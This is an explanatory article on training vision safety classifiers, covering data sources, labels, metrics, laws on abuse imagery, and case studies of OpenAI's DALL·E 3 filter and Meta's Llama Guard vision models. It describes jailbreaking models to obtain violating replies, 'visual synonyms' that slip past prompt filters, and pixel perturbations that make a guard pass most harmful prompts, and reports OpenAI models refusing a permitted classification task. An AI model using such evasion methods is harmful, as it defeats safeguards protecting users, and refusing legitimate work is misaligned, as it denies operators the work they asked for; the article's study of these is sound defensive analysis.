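# Generated and Real Images in the Training of Vision Guard Classifiers

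## What a vision guard classifier is and what data it needs

A guard model is a classifier that labels the inputs or outputs of another AI system as safe or unsafe. Most guard models are language models trained further for this task. A vision guard classifier takes in an image, often with a user's request and an assistant's reply, and outputs whether the material breaks a safety policy, the written rule on what counts as a violation. OpenAI, Meta, Google, NVIDIA and open research groups have all built such classifiers.

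A guard can check the input to the model it protects or the model's output. With a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and produces text, an input guard checks what the user sends before it reaches the model, and an output guard checks the reply before the user gets it. With an image generator, an output guard checks the generated picture. Google's *ShieldGemma model card* recommends ShieldGemma 2, the company's 2025 classifier, as an input filter for vision-language models and an output filter for image generators.

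Online platforms had moderation tools long before chatbots. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023), which introduced Meta's first guard model (for text only), gave several reasons why these tools were not enough. They did not distinguish a user asking for something from an assistant providing it. Each tool enforced one fixed policy, and outsiders could not retrain it. The underlying models were also small. Llama Guard instead receives the policy as part of its input, so an operator can change the rules by changing the text. ShieldGemma 2 works similarly. The operator enters a rule, asks whether the image violates it, and gets the probability that the model's answer is "Yes". The operator then chooses the probability above which the system blocks the image.

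### Three classification tasks

Image classification means judging an image alone against the policy. A photograph of a kitchen knife on a chopping board, for example, would be acceptable under almost any policy. Prompt classification means judging the user's request together with the image, and response classification means judging the assistant's reply in light of both. Every row below uses the knife photograph, but the labels differ.

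| What the user asks about the knife | What the assistant replies | Image | Prompt | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How to dice an onion with it | Explains the cut | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| How to dice an onion with it | Suggests using it on a noisy neighbour | Safe | Safe | Unsafe |
| How to attack someone with it | Declines | Safe | Unsafe | Safe |
| How to attack someone with it | Gives instructions | Safe | Unsafe | Unsafe |

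Harmless prompts do sometimes get unsafe responses, as in the second row. Inan and colleagues give the example of a user who asks how to buy a tiger in America and an assistant that recommends stealing one from a zoo. Their dataset has 13,997 prompt-response pairs, with 6,769 unsafe prompts and 7,447 unsafe responses, so at least 678 pairs have a harmless prompt and an unsafe response.

Each task needs different training material. Labeled photographs are enough to train an image classifier, but a developer also needs requests and replies to teach a model that a refusal is safe even when the request was not.

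### Where the harm can lie

In the most familiar case, the image depicts something harmful, such as a mutilated body or a sexual act. A guard needs to recognise what the picture shows, and any accompanying text may add little.

Text in an image can carry some or all of its meaning, so it can also make the image harmful. A classifier that recognises objects but cannot read will pass a photograph of a sheet of paper on a desk, because the objects are harmless, even if the handwriting on the sheet explains how to build a pipe bomb.

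Combined harm occurs when an image and words are each harmless alone but harmful together. The sentence "These don't belong on our street" is a complaint to the council when it appears with a photograph of overflowing bins, but it is hateful with a photograph of a family outside a mosque. The words may come from the user's request or from a caption inside the image, so combined harm can overlap with text in images. A developer who labels images and sentences separately will mark all of this material safe, and the guard will learn that it is safe.

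### The parts of a training example

A full training example for a vision guard has up to six parts. A person or a model can supply each part, regardless of which supplied the others.

| Part | When people supply it | When a model supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Image | A photograph, scan, screenshot or drawing | An image generator or editing model makes or alters it |
| Request | A user or a hired writer types it | A language model writes it |
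| Reply | A person writes it | An assistant model writes it |
| Policy | Staff draft it | A language model drafts or rewrites it |
| Label | An annotator decides | A model assigns safe or unsafe |
| Explanation (optional) | An annotator gives reasons | A model writes out the reasons |

Llama Guard's text dataset, for example, combines human prompts and labels with model-written replies. Inan and colleagues took the opening human messages from an existing collection by the AI company Anthropic and discarded the assistant's answers. One of Meta's Llama models then wrote new replies, some cooperative and some refusing. Meta's in-house red team, the staff who probe models for weaknesses, labelled each prompt and each reply as safe or unsafe and assigned a category to both. Calling the whole dataset either "synthetic" or "human" would therefore be misleading. Describing a vision dataset as synthetic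 is misleading in the same way if the developer doesn't say which part a model made.

It matters because the parts fail in different ways. A guard trained on a model's labels learns that model's mistakes. Requests written by a language model may be tidier than anything real users type. If every harmful image in a training set is generated and every harmless one is real, a guard could score perfectly in training by telling generated images from real ones, without learning anything about harm. Avoiding this requires both generated and real images among the harmful examples and among the harmless ones.

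A label only has meaning relative to a policy, though the policy is easy to overlook because it often stays the same across thousands of examples. Inan and colleagues built this into their training by sometimes deleting the categories that an example violated from the policy text and changing its label from unsafe to safe, without changing the conversation.

### Why harmful images are scarce

A developer needs many examples of particular kinds of violent or explicit images, and some kinds may be rare online. If one web image in ten thousand showed self-harm, finding 5,000 examples would mean searching 50 million images. The search would also require a tool that can already recognise self-harm, which is what the developer is trying to build. Even collections built specifically from harmful material are lopsided. Llama Guard's dataset has 3,915 prompts about criminal planning and 89 about suicide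 and self-harm.

Finding an image does not give someone the right to use it. A photographer or news agency usually holds the copyright, and a licence to print a war photograph may not cover training on it or redistributing it in a dataset. People whose injury or humiliation ended up online are also unlikely to have agreed to become training data. *Exploring responsible applications of Synthetic Data to advance Online Safety Research* (Johansson, Bright and colleagues, 2024), a report from the Alan Turing Institute in London, treats privacy as one of the main obstacles in this field. It also notes the harm that annotators suffer from looking at such material all day.

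These problems are the standard argument for synthetic data. Johansson and colleagues describe three properties that its makers aim for. Flexibility is the ability to scale up a category that is rare in the original data, fidelity is closeness to the genuine data, and privacy is how well the synthetic data hide the original records. Fidelity and privacy can conflict, because a very faithful copy may reveal the records it came from. Johansson and colleagues also warn that synthetic data can carry the biases of the model that made them, that they cannot capture changes in the world after the original collection, and that a published set of harmful examples could help people produce more harm. They also cite growing concern that models get worse when trained even partly on synthetic data.

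Using generated images may do little to protect annotators. A generated picture of a wound is still unpleasant, and anyone who checks its label has to look at it. Generating the image does avoid exposing a real person's injury in a photograph. To spare annotators as well, a model has to assign the labels instead, which is a separate decision with its own drawbacks.

### Legal limits on abuse imagery

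For child sexual abuse material the obstacle is criminal law, and switching from collecting images to generating them does not remove it.

Section 2256 of title 18 of the United States Code, *Definitions for chapter*, defines child pornography under US federal law. The definition covers images whose production involved a real minor, images altered to show an identifiable minor, and computer-generated images that are "indistinguishable from" a real minor in sexually explicit conduct. An image belongs to the last group if an ordinary viewer would conclude that it shows an actual child, and drawings and cartoons are excluded. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Child Pornography*, a 1996 statute had covered any image that appeared to show a minor, but in 2002 the Supreme Court held it unconstitutional as applied to pictures made without actual minors. Congress responded with the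 PROTECT Act of 2003, which introduced the present, narrower wording.

The same act added section 1466A, *Obscene visual representations of the sexual abuse of children*, to the United States Code. The section makes it a crime to knowingly produce, distribute, receive or possess obscene depictions of a minor in sexually explicit conduct. It covers drawings, and the child need not exist. The section lists one affirmative defence to possession, for a person who had fewer than three such images and promptly destroyed them or reported them to the police, without letting anyone else see them. This defence doesn't help a developer train a classifier, because it covers at most two images and doesn't let the developer keep them.

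In Britain, creating, possessing or distributing such images is illegal whether or not AI made them, as the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) factsheet restates. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) also creates an offence, for England and Wales, of making, adapting, possessing or supplying a thing "made or adapted for use for creating" these images, with up to five years in prison. In late August 2026 the official text still marked that section as not in force. Once it is, a developer who fine-tuned an image generator to produce training examples of abuse would seem to fall within the offence. There is a defence for acts done to prevent or detect crime, but the accused has to prove it.

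The law has also hindered safety testing. Hanson (2025), a government minister, wrote in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies* that companies were legally blocked from testing whether their models could produce abuse images, or faced significant legal risk if they tried. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* proposed letting ministers authorise AI developers and charities as testers. Section 111 of the Act, in force since 29 June 2026, allows ministers to create a defence for authorised testers through regulations. Its definition of testing covers finding out whether a technology can create prohibited material, but does not mention the separate activity of assembling images to train a detector.

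The European Union is making a similar change. The European Parliament's *Combating child sexual abuse* (2026) announces that on 22 June 2026 negotiators for Parliament and the member states' governments agreed on an updated directive. *A Win for Children, With More Work Ahead*, a response from the child protection network ECPAT, says the new definition clearly covers AI-generated content, including content produced for personal use.

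A developer can also hold illegal images by accident. The Washington Examiner's *Senators introduce bipartisan bill to purge child sexual abuse* reports that Stanford University researchers found more than 3,000 entries of suspected child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a web dataset used to train many image generators. The bill would give legal protection to companies that follow guidelines on screening their data and act in good faith. Screening means removing the material, as Google did for ShieldGemma 2, so a guard trained on screened data has no examples of it to learn from.

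### Why harmless and borderline examples matter

A classifier trained only on harmful images could label every image unsafe and never make a training error, so it also needs harmless images to learn when to answer "safe". Safe prompts make up about 52% of Llama Guard's dataset (7,228 of 13,997).

The choice of harmless images matters as much as their number. Images of sunsets and puppies teach a guard very little about where violence begins. Borderline examples, whether harmless or harmful, teach it more. Harmless ones include an operation in progress, stage blood in a school play, and a kitchen knife in a cook's hand. Without borderline examples, a guard may learn a shortcut, such as "blood means unsafe", that works on most of the training set but blocks a medical student's images of surgery. Policies tend to focus on these borderline cases. Google's rule on violence, for example, prohibits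 "gratuitous" violence, which a model can't learn to recognize just by learning to detect blood. Google warns that ShieldGemma 2 is highly sensitive to how the user words the policy and may behave unpredictably where the wording requires an understanding of nuance.

### Measuring the result

Suppose a guard classifies 1,000 images, of which 100 are harmful.

| | Guard flags it | Guard passes it | Total |
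|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful images | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless images | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

- Precision is the share of flagged images that really are harmful: 80 / 125 = 64%.
- Recall is the share of harmful images that the guard flags: 80 / 100 = 80%.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which here comes to 71%. It is low whenever either of the two is low.
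- The false positive rate is the share of harmless images that the guard flags by mistake: 45 / 900 = 5%.

Recall alone is easy to inflate. A guard that flagged all 1,000 images would have 100% recall, but only 10% precision and a 100% false positive rate. Most guards output a score, so the operator can choose the threshold for blocking an image. A higher threshold blocks fewer harmless images but misses more harmful ones.

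Precision and F1 also depend on the share of harmful images in the test set. When the same guard, with its 80% recall and 5% false positive rate, is tested on 500 harmful and 500 harmless images, precision rises to 94%. On a service where 100 of every 10,000 uploads are harmful, it catches 80 of them and wrongly flags 495 harmless ones, so precision drops to 14%. Test sets are often close to balanced (Llama Guard's was a random quarter of a dataset in which about half the prompts were unsafe), so a high precision score in a paper may be a poor guide to precision on a live service.

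The false positive rate does not change with that mix, but it depends on which harmless examples the testers chose. For example, when Inan and colleagues compared Llama Guard with commercial moderation tools, they scored the tools in each category only against plainly benign text and left out text that violated some other category. They cautioned that leaving out these harder cases could make the tools look better than they were.

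## DALL·E 3: an early image filter trained on the generator's own output

DALL·E 3, which OpenAI released in October 2023, generated images from written prompts. One of its safeguards was a classifier that checked every finished image for "racy" content, meaning nudity or sexual content. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) explains how the company built it. The classifier only classified images, and only for one fixed category, so it was much simpler than later guards that take a written policy as input. Its training images came from the image generator, and its first labels came from a model that did not take the images as input.

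Users could get around a text filter on prompts with what OpenAI calls visual synonyms. For instance, someone who wanted a picture of blood could ask for "red liquid". Because those words are harmless, the system also had to check the generated image.

The classifier had two parts. CLIP, an earlier model trained to match pictures with captions, converted each picture into a list of numbers representing its content. A small second model turned those numbers into a safety score. OpenAI kept CLIP frozen and trained only the small model. Training this way takes little compute, but the small model can't recover any detail that CLIP leaves out.

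### Labels taken from the prompt

OpenAI labeled its training pictures by running a text moderation system on users' prompts. The system sorted the prompts into safe and unsafe, and each generated picture got the label of the prompt that produced it.

This works only if pictures closely follow their prompts. OpenAI found that they did not always, and that some prompts flagged as unsafe produced safe pictures. Harmless prompts can also produce unsafe pictures. The door prompt below is invented. The picnic prompt paraphrases one of the harmless prompts that OpenAI says occasionally led an early version of DALL·E 3 to produce suggestive pictures. OpenAI found this problem most noticeable in images of women.

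| Prompt | Label from the prompt | What the picture shows | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A couple making love behind a closed bedroom door | Unsafe | A corridor and a closed door | Safe |
| Someone enjoying a picnic in the park | Safe | A picnicker in a suggestive pose | Unsafe |

If each picture takes its label from its prompt, the door picture trains the classifier to score corridors and doors higher, which causes false positives, and the picnic picture trains it to score suggestive poses lower, which causes misses.

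Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a training set has 1,000 nearly identical pictures of closed doors, and 300 are labelled unsafe because they came from flagged prompts. The classifier can't tell these pictures apart, so it has to give them all about the same score. The usual training loss is lowest when that score equals the share labelled unsafe, which is 0.3 when it should be 0. If the set also has 1,000 similar suggestive pictures, 400 of them from harmless prompts, the score that minimizes the loss for those is 0.6 when it should be 1. A threshold of 0.5 still separates the two groups on average, but scores for individual pictures vary, and a gap of 0.3 leaves much less room for that variation than a gap of 1. If 600 of the suggestive pictures had come from harmless prompts, their score would be about 0.4 and the classifier would pass most of them.

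The errors also fall on the very pictures an output filter is meant to catch, the ones the prompt filter let through. If the same text system filters the prompts and labels the pictures, it labels every one of those pictures "safe". A classifier that learned such labels perfectly would only repeat the prompt filter's decisions.

### Cleaning the labels

Checking every picture by hand would have taken too long, so OpenAI used an image analysis service from Microsoft. For each picture, the service returned a confidence score and a yes-or-no decision on whether the picture was racy. OpenAI found the yes-or-no decision unreliable for its purposes and used the score instead.

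OpenAI ranked the pictures by that score, keeping those labelled racy and those labelled non-racy in separate lists. People then checked an even sample of 1,024 pictures. OpenAI used their judgements to set the threshold and relabelled the dataset accordingly.

After this step, the labels still came from a model, but one that scores the image itself, an approach that also matters for Google's ShieldGemma 2. The closed door would now get a low score and the label "safe", whatever its prompt. The weak point is Microsoft's model, because no threshold can separate a suggestive drawing from a landscape if the model gives both the same low score.

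OpenAI does not report how many of the 1,024 pictures had the wrong label, a number that would directly measure how often the prompt's label fails. It also omits the size of the full dataset and the number of labels that changed.

### Pasting racy patches into harmless pictures

Some pictures were harmless except for one small area, and the classifier tended to miss them. OpenAI made training examples of this kind by cutting and pasting:

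1. It selected 100,000 racy and 100,000 non-racy pictures. Because some labels might still be wrong after cleaning, it used an already trained racy classifier and kept racy pictures with high scores and non-racy pictures with low scores.
2. In each non-racy picture it chose a random region covering 20% of the area and filled it with a racy picture. The result counted as racy.
3. It made a second copy of the same non-racy picture and filled the same region with another non-racy picture. The result counted as non-racy.

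The harmless copies made patch edges appear equally often in both classes, so that only the content of the patch differed. Without them, every picture with a pasted patch would have been racy, and the classifier could have learned to detect the edges of the patch.

Selecting pictures by score makes the labels more reliable but removes borderline examples, which get middling scores. The pasted pictures therefore taught the classifier to find small areas of obviously racy content, but would have taught it much less about where racy content begins. In an early trial, DALL·E 3 produced one edge case, nudity in a medical context, which OpenAI counted as a breach of its policy.

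### The scores at each stage

OpenAI measured the classifier after each change. The table below gives the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the classifier scores a random racy picture above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 50%. OpenAI chose the column names and does not explain how it assembled the four test sets. "Alpha" presumably refers to the early trial with users.

| Stage (AUC, %) | eval1 | human | redteam2 | alpha |
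|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels mostly from prompts | 88.9 | 84.1 | 98.4 | 63.7 |
| Tuned training settings | 92.5 | 92.5 | 99.3 | 73.9 |
| Labels cleaned with Microsoft's service | 95.7 | 94.4 | 99.1 | 81.1 |
| More cleaned data | 95.7 | 93.9 | 98.8 | 82.6 |
| Cut-and-paste pictures | 95.6 | 94.6 | 98.8 | 85.1 |

The classifier trained mostly on prompt labels scored 98.4% on one test set and 63.7% on another, so either score alone would have been a poor measure of its quality. On the alpha set, better training settings added 10.2 points and cleaning the labels added 7.2, so bad labels were only part of the problem.

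OpenAI also reported recall and false positive rates, including results on hard64, a set of 64 racy pictures, many with only a small offensive area. The last column gives counts calculated from OpenAI's percentages.

| Stage | eval1 recall | eval1 false positives | alpha recall | hard64 recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels mostly from prompts | 88.9% | 22.3% | 73.5% | 1.6% (1 of 64) |
| The same, with three crops | 88.9% | 22.3% | 77.6% | 3.1% (2) |
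| Tuned training settings | 87.6% | 16.9% | 83.0% | 10.9% (7) |
| Labels cleaned with Microsoft's service | 87.4% | 9.6% | 89.8% | 37.5% (24) |
| More cleaned data | 88.2% | 10.6% | 92.5% | 48.4% (31) |
| Cut-and-paste pictures | 88.1% | 10.4% | 92.5% | 64.1% (41) |
| The same, with three crops | 88.1% | 10.4% | 93.9% | 78.1% (50) |

Cleaning the labels cut false positives on eval1 from 16.9% to 9.6% and raised recall on the alpha set from 83.0% to 89.8%. Both changes would be expected if the prompt labels had contained errors like those in the door and picnic examples.

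The cut-and-paste pictures barely changed the results on eval1, but they helped the classifier catch ten more of the 64 hard pictures in Hard64. That set has no harmless pictures, so it can't measure over-flagging, though false positives on eval1 fell slightly at the same stage. Hard64 is also small, so each picture is worth 1.6 percentage points.

The rows with three crops involve no new training. The classifier normally scored only a crop from the centre of a picture, which can leave out half the area if the picture is twice as wide as it is high. With three crops, it also scored one at each end and kept the highest of the three scores. This can only add flags, so false positives should rise or stay the same. On eval1 they stayed the same, perhaps because its pictures were square and the three crops were identical. If so, the results don't show how many harmless wide or tall pictures the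 extra crops would block.

When the classifier flagged an image, the system ran the prompt again and used the classifier to steer the new image away from racy content. OpenAI reports that unintended or borderline racy output fell to 0.7% on a set of prompts chosen to provoke it. However, its evaluations relied on output classifiers to label the images. If the racy-content classifier was used for this test, any racy image it missed would have been counted as harmless.

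### What OpenAI has disclosed since

DALL·E 3's filter only had to classify images that DALL·E 3 had generated, so generated images were suitable training data. In March 2025, OpenAI built image generation into GPT-4o and let users upload pictures for editing, so the filters had to handle real images too.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes a new kind of output filter, a multimodal reasoning model "custom-trained to reason about content policies". Its account of the safety measures does not say what images OpenAI trained this model on, how many there were or who labelled them. The addendum gives more detail on a classifier that sorts uploads by whether they show a photorealistic child, a photorealistic adult or neither. OpenAI based this classifier on an under-18 classifier from its video generator, Sora, but gives no source for the training images. In a test on close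 to 4,000 images, it caught 97% of the photorealistic children, with a precision of 80%.

OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, published in April, doesn't give this information about its safety model either, mentioning only "new training" in response to feedback. It does report a test in which OpenAI generated 3,112 pictures from prompts designed to produce forbidden images. A grading model, using the consensus of ten judgements, found that 685 of the pictures broke the policy. The other 2,427, or 78%, did not, so labelling every picture unsafe because of its prompt's purpose would have mislabelled most of them.

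The prompt filter alone also missed many of the bad pictures. Of the 685 bad pictures, it caught 529 (77.2%) and the image filter caught 598 (87.3%). Together they caught 658. In "thinking" mode, where the model reasons and can search the web before it draws, the prompt filter caught 222 of 464 bad pictures (47.8%), and the image filter caught 357 (76.9%). The prompts were deliberately difficult and a model labeled which pictures were bad, so these rates don't apply to ordinary use.

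OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) lists broad sources for the image generator's training data: the public internet, partner organisations, users, human trainers and researchers. It does not list sources for the safety model's training data. OpenAI says only that it trained the safety model to reason about "prompt intent and content policies", and repeats the remark about new training.

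OpenAI has given slightly more detail about a separate product, the free moderation model it offers to outside developers. According to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), the training data combine de-identified real-world data, expert annotation and "targeted synthetic data generation". OpenAI also used active learning, in which the model's own results help decide which examples people label next. The model accepts images in six of its 13 categories, covering self-harm, sexual content and violence. The document does not separate image data from text data, so readers cannot tell whether any of the synthetic data were images. The one synthetic set it describes consists of sentences built from templates, and all the scores it reports are for text.

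The clearest account of where the images came from concerns a classifier that OpenAI released in November 2026 to detect child sexual abuse material. Its model card (OpenAI, 2026) has separate sections on dataset composition, data handling and duplicate removal. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) explain in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that OpenAI trained and tested the classifier on access-controlled data from past cases, through a partnership with the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a US child protection organisation.

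OpenAI also broke down the results by age, race and sex. The classifier's main signal caught about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups reported. Rodriguez and colleagues call on OpenAI to investigate the cause of the gap. They add that other developers of such classifiers publish no model cards, so nobody can tell whether their products do better.

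## Llama Guard 3 Vision and Llama Guard 4: collected images with model-written replies

Meta's vision guards check conversations in which a user uploads an image and an assistant answers in text. They classify the request or the reply, using the image as context, whereas OpenAI's DALL·E 3 filter classified finished pictures. *Llama Guard 3 Vision* (Chi, Karn and colleagues, November 2024) introduced the first of these guards.

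Meta built Llama Guard 3 Vision from Llama 3.2 11B, a vision-language model. Each input contains a numbered list of unsafe categories, an instruction to judge either the user's messages or the assistant's, and the conversation with its image. The guard outputs "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the numbers of the violated categories.

The 13 categories come from MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks. They include violent crimes, privacy, hate, sexual content and elections, and every definition begins with "Responses that". No category is defined by a kind of picture, so a photograph of a rifle can appear in a safe or unsafe example, depending on the request and the reply. Chi and colleagues warn developers not to use the guard for image classification, and their dataset has no examples of an image judged alone.

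### How Meta made the examples

Meta collected human-written prompts, each paired with an image, and had its in-house Llama models write the replies, some benign and some violating. Because models trained for safety tend to refuse harmful requests, Meta got violating replies by jailbreaking, which means wording a request to get past a model's refusals.

Chi and colleagues do not name the jailbreaks. The choice of jailbreak matters because it can leave traces in the reply. A model prompted to play a film villain may answer in the villain's voice, and a guard could learn to flag the voice instead of the harmful advice. Harmful replies on a live service sometimes follow ordinary questions and would lack these traces.

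The dataset has 62,534 examples, with 22,500 for prompt classification and 40,034 for response classification. That is about four and a half times as many as the 13,997 pairs in the dataset for the original text-only Llama Guard. The number of different images may be much smaller, because one photograph can appear with several prompts and one prompt can get several replies. If every response example reused one of the 22,500 prompts, each prompt would have about 1.8 replies on average. Chi and colleagues do not report the number of different images or the number of unsafe examples.

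### Labels from people and from Llama 3.1 405B

Either a person or Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest model at the time, labelled each example. Meta's red team had labelled all the examples for the first Llama Guard. Chi and colleagues do not say what share of the labels came from the model or compare those labels with human ones, so nobody outside Meta can estimate how many of the model's labels are wrong.

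The public version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B accepts only text. Chi and colleagues do not explain whether Meta used an internal version that accepts images, gave the model a written description of each image, or gave it only the text of the conversation.

From the text alone, the model could still label many replies correctly, because a reply that explains how to pick a particular lock, for example, usually names the lock. Prompts are harder to label this way. "Where can I get one of these?" is harmless with a photograph of a bicycle but may be unsafe with a photograph of a hand grenade, so labelling it without the picture is guesswork. OpenAI's first labels for DALL·E 3 had a similar weakness.

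### Text conversations with dummy images

Meta also had a large set of labelled text-only conversations, which it had used to train its text classifier Llama Guard 3. Chi and colleagues took examples from this set and attached dummy images, which are fillers that let a text conversation fit the format of an image conversation. They do not describe the fillers, which could be as simple as blank squares, and say only that the purpose was to improve performance and robustness.

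The examples probably improve coverage. A request for a nerve agent recipe is unsafe whatever picture comes with it, so Meta could reuse its old label without finding a suitable photograph. The examples may also keep the guard's classifications from depending on whether an image is present.

The dummy images may also teach the guard to ignore pictures, because the text alone determines the label in those examples. This would hardly matter if a tenth of the training examples had dummy images, but if most did, the guard could do well in training without learning much about images. The actual share is unknown. It is also unclear whether the totals of 22,500 and 40,034 include these examples. If they do, the number of informative images is lower still.

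Any count of real and generated images in this dataset would have to exclude the blank filler squares, because they are neither real images of anything nor the output of an image generator.

### Dropping and shuffling the categories

Meta varied the policy text between training examples. It removed a random number of the categories that the conversation did not violate, and it shuffled the category numbers. Hate might be number 10 in one example and number 3 in the next, with the correct answer changed to match. The guard therefore has to use the list it is given, because memorised category numbers would produce wrong answers.

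According to Chi and colleagues, removing categories from the list teaches the guard to consider only the ones that remain. The method they describe seems too weak for that. If Meta removes only categories that a conversation does not violate, every unsafe example still lists the category it violates. The guard is then never trained on harmful material that the listed categories allow, and it could learn to answer "unsafe" without checking whether the list covers the harm.

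Inan and colleagues avoided this in the first Llama Guard by sometimes deleting violated categories as well. Chi and colleagues call their approach similar, so they may have done the same, but they do not mention it. An operator who deletes the specialised advice category, for example because the assistant serves doctors, should test whether the guard stops flagging medical answers.

### Where the images came from

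Neither the paper nor Meta's model card, *Llama-Guard-3-11B-Vision*, gives the source of the images or indicates whether any were generated. Meta describes the dataset as a hybrid of human-generated and synthetically generated data, but the only parts it identifies as synthetic are the replies, which Llama models wrote, and the labels, which Llama 3.1 405B assigned.

Meta's privacy rule is a hint that at least some of the images were real. Chi and colleagues count identifying a person in a picture as a potential privacy violation. When a user uploads an image of a real person and asks "What makes her famous?", the guard is trained to label any attempt at identification unsafe, even if the assistant gets the name wrong. The natural way to build such examples is with photographs of real people. Because the rule covers any attempt, the guard does not need to recognise the person to detect a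 violation.

In its instructions to developers, on the Llama Guard 3 page of *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, Meta warns that the guard "does not support" evaluating images made with generative AI. This may be because Meta trained and tested it only on real images, or because Meta never measured its performance on generated ones, whatever the training set contained.

The warning is hard to follow. Users rarely say how an uploaded picture was made, so an operator would first need another classifier to separate generated images from real ones. Meta does not suggest what to do with the generated ones.

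### Two figures for image resolution

Meta has also published conflicting figures for the guard's input image resolution. Chi and colleagues report that it rescales each image into four tiles of 560 × 560 pixels. Meta gives the size as 224 × 224 on the model card, and Microsoft's copy still had that figure after an August 2025 update.

Four tiles of 560 × 560 hold about 1.25 million pixels, 25 times as many as one image of 224 × 224. If the tiles form a square, a line of handwriting that takes up 2% of the picture's height would be about 22 pixels tall at the larger size and 4 or 5 at the smaller one, which is probably too few to read. The discrepancy therefore matters for whether the guard could have learned from text in images.

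### Scores on Meta's own test

Chi and colleagues compared the guard with OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on an internal test set. The OpenAI models received the same list of categories but no extra training.

| Task and model | Precision | Recall | F1 | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts: Llama Guard 3 Vision | 0.891 | 0.623 | 0.733 | 0.052 |
| Prompts: GPT-4o | 0.544 | 0.843 | 0.661 | 0.485 |
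| Prompts: GPT-4o mini | 0.488 | 0.943 | 0.643 | 0.681 |
| Replies: Llama Guard 3 Vision | 0.961 | 0.916 | 0.938 | 0.016 |
| Replies: GPT-4o | 0.579 | 0.788 | 0.667 | 0.243 |
| Replies: GPT-4o mini | 0.526 | 0.820 | 0.641 | 0.313 |

The comparison favors Llama Guard 3 Vision. OpenAI's models sometimes refused to do the classification, and Chi and colleagues counted each refusal as "unsafe", which raises recall on harmful examples but adds false positives on harmless ones. The OpenAI models also weren't trained on Meta's reading of the policy. Meta later dropped such comparisons, explaining in the Llama Guard 4 model card that competitors' models typically don't follow the specific policy its classifier had learned.

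The share of harmful examples in the test set is missing from the paper, but the scores are enough to work it out. If h is that share, then

precision = h × recall / (h × recall + (1 − h) × false positive rate)

Solving for h gives about 41% for prompts and 30% for replies. The two OpenAI models' scores give the same shares to within a percentage point. The share is likely to be lower on most live services, and so is the precision.

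### Why prompts were harder than replies

The guard missed about 38% of harmful prompts but only 8% of harmful replies. Chi and colleagues attribute the gap to ambiguous prompts. Their example is a user who asks "how do I buy this" about a picture of several objects. If only some of them are legal to buy, the right label depends on which one the user means. They recommend checking the reply in such cases, because the assistant has to choose an interpretation to answer.

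This explanation is plausible, but other causes could have contributed. Meta had almost twice as many training examples for replies as for prompts. The policy also defines its categories only in terms of responses, so annotators labeling prompts have to decide what counts as a request for a forbidden response. They could reasonably disagree, and Chi and colleagues do not report how often annotators agreed.

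The scores also varied by category. For replies, F1 was lowest for child exploitation (0.698), followed by specialised advice (0.764) and sex crimes (0.797), and highest for indiscriminate weapons such as nerve gas and nuclear bombs (0.995). Without the number of test examples in each category, readers cannot tell how much of the variation is chance.

The F1 scores for defamation (0.967) and elections (0.957) are surprisingly high. Chi and colleagues caution that judging defamation and election misinformation can require current factual knowledge, which a fine-tuned model may lack. The false statements in the test may have been obvious. Or most test replies on these topics may have been unsafe, in which case the guard could do well by recognising the topic without checking any facts.

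### What small changes to the image did

Chi and colleagues also changed the pixels of images in 100 harmful conversations to try to make the guard answer "safe". Even small changes had a large effect on prompt classification.

| Change to the image | Harmful prompts passed as safe | Harmful replies passed as safe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 6% |
| Small | 70% | 22% |
| Unlimited | 82% | 27% |

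Chi and colleagues conclude that the guard relies mainly on the reply when it has one. They call this encouraging, since an attacker who controls the image can't easily change what the assistant writes. They still advise operators to run both prompt and response classification.

The same finding makes the F1 of 0.938 weaker evidence that the guard understands images. If the guard relies mostly on the reply, a text-only classifier might have scored nearly as well on the same conversations. Chi and colleagues do not report a run with the images removed, which would have shown how much the images contributed. The prompt score of 0.733 is a better guide to whether the guard learned anything from Meta's images, because the guard can't use a reply when it classifies prompts.

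### What Meta added for Llama Guard 4

Meta released Llama Guard 4 in April 2025 to replace both its text classifier and its vision guard. The new model has 12 billion parameters and accepts several images at once. Meta made it by removing parts of Llama 4 Scout, a larger vision-language model, and fine-tuning what remained for safety classification. The model card, on the same page as Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025), briefly describes the training data.

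Meta started with the training data from two older guards when it built Llama Guard 4. One was the text classifier Llama Guard 3 8B, whose model card, Meta's *Llama-Guard-3-8B*, describes moderation in eight languages. The other was Llama Guard 3 Vision, which supplied the image examples. Llama Guard 4's training data therefore included the same jailbroken replies, model-assigned labels and images of unknown origin.

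Meta also added examples with more than one image, most of them with two to five, and multilingual text, some written by expert annotators and some translated from English. The final blend has roughly three text-only examples for every example with at least one image. Meta does not say how many examples there are in total, how many have several images, or who labelled the examples.

Multi-image examples cover harm that a guard can't find by checking pictures one at a time. Suppose a user sends a photograph of a house and a photograph of its owners at an airport, then asks how long the house will be empty. Each photograph is harmless alone, but together with the question they could help a burglar. Meta does not give examples of its own or explain how it chose the combinations. It might have used sets that people uploaded together, or it might have combined images it already had. Sets of unrelated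 images would be easy to produce but would do little to train the guard to judge images together.

It is unclear whether the blend still contains the inherited dummy images. Llama Guard 4 trained directly on text-only examples, so it had less need for them. But if Meta kept them and counted them as images, the share of informative images is below a quarter.

Meta's instructions for developers changed little. On the Llama Guard 4 page of its *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, Meta repeats that the guard does not support AI-generated images and is not designed to classify images alone. It also asks that any text submitted with an image be in English, although it advertises the guard as multilingual. The most likely explanation is that the multilingual examples contain only text. The guard now receives each image as tiles of 336 × 336 pixels, plus a shrunken copy of the whole picture.

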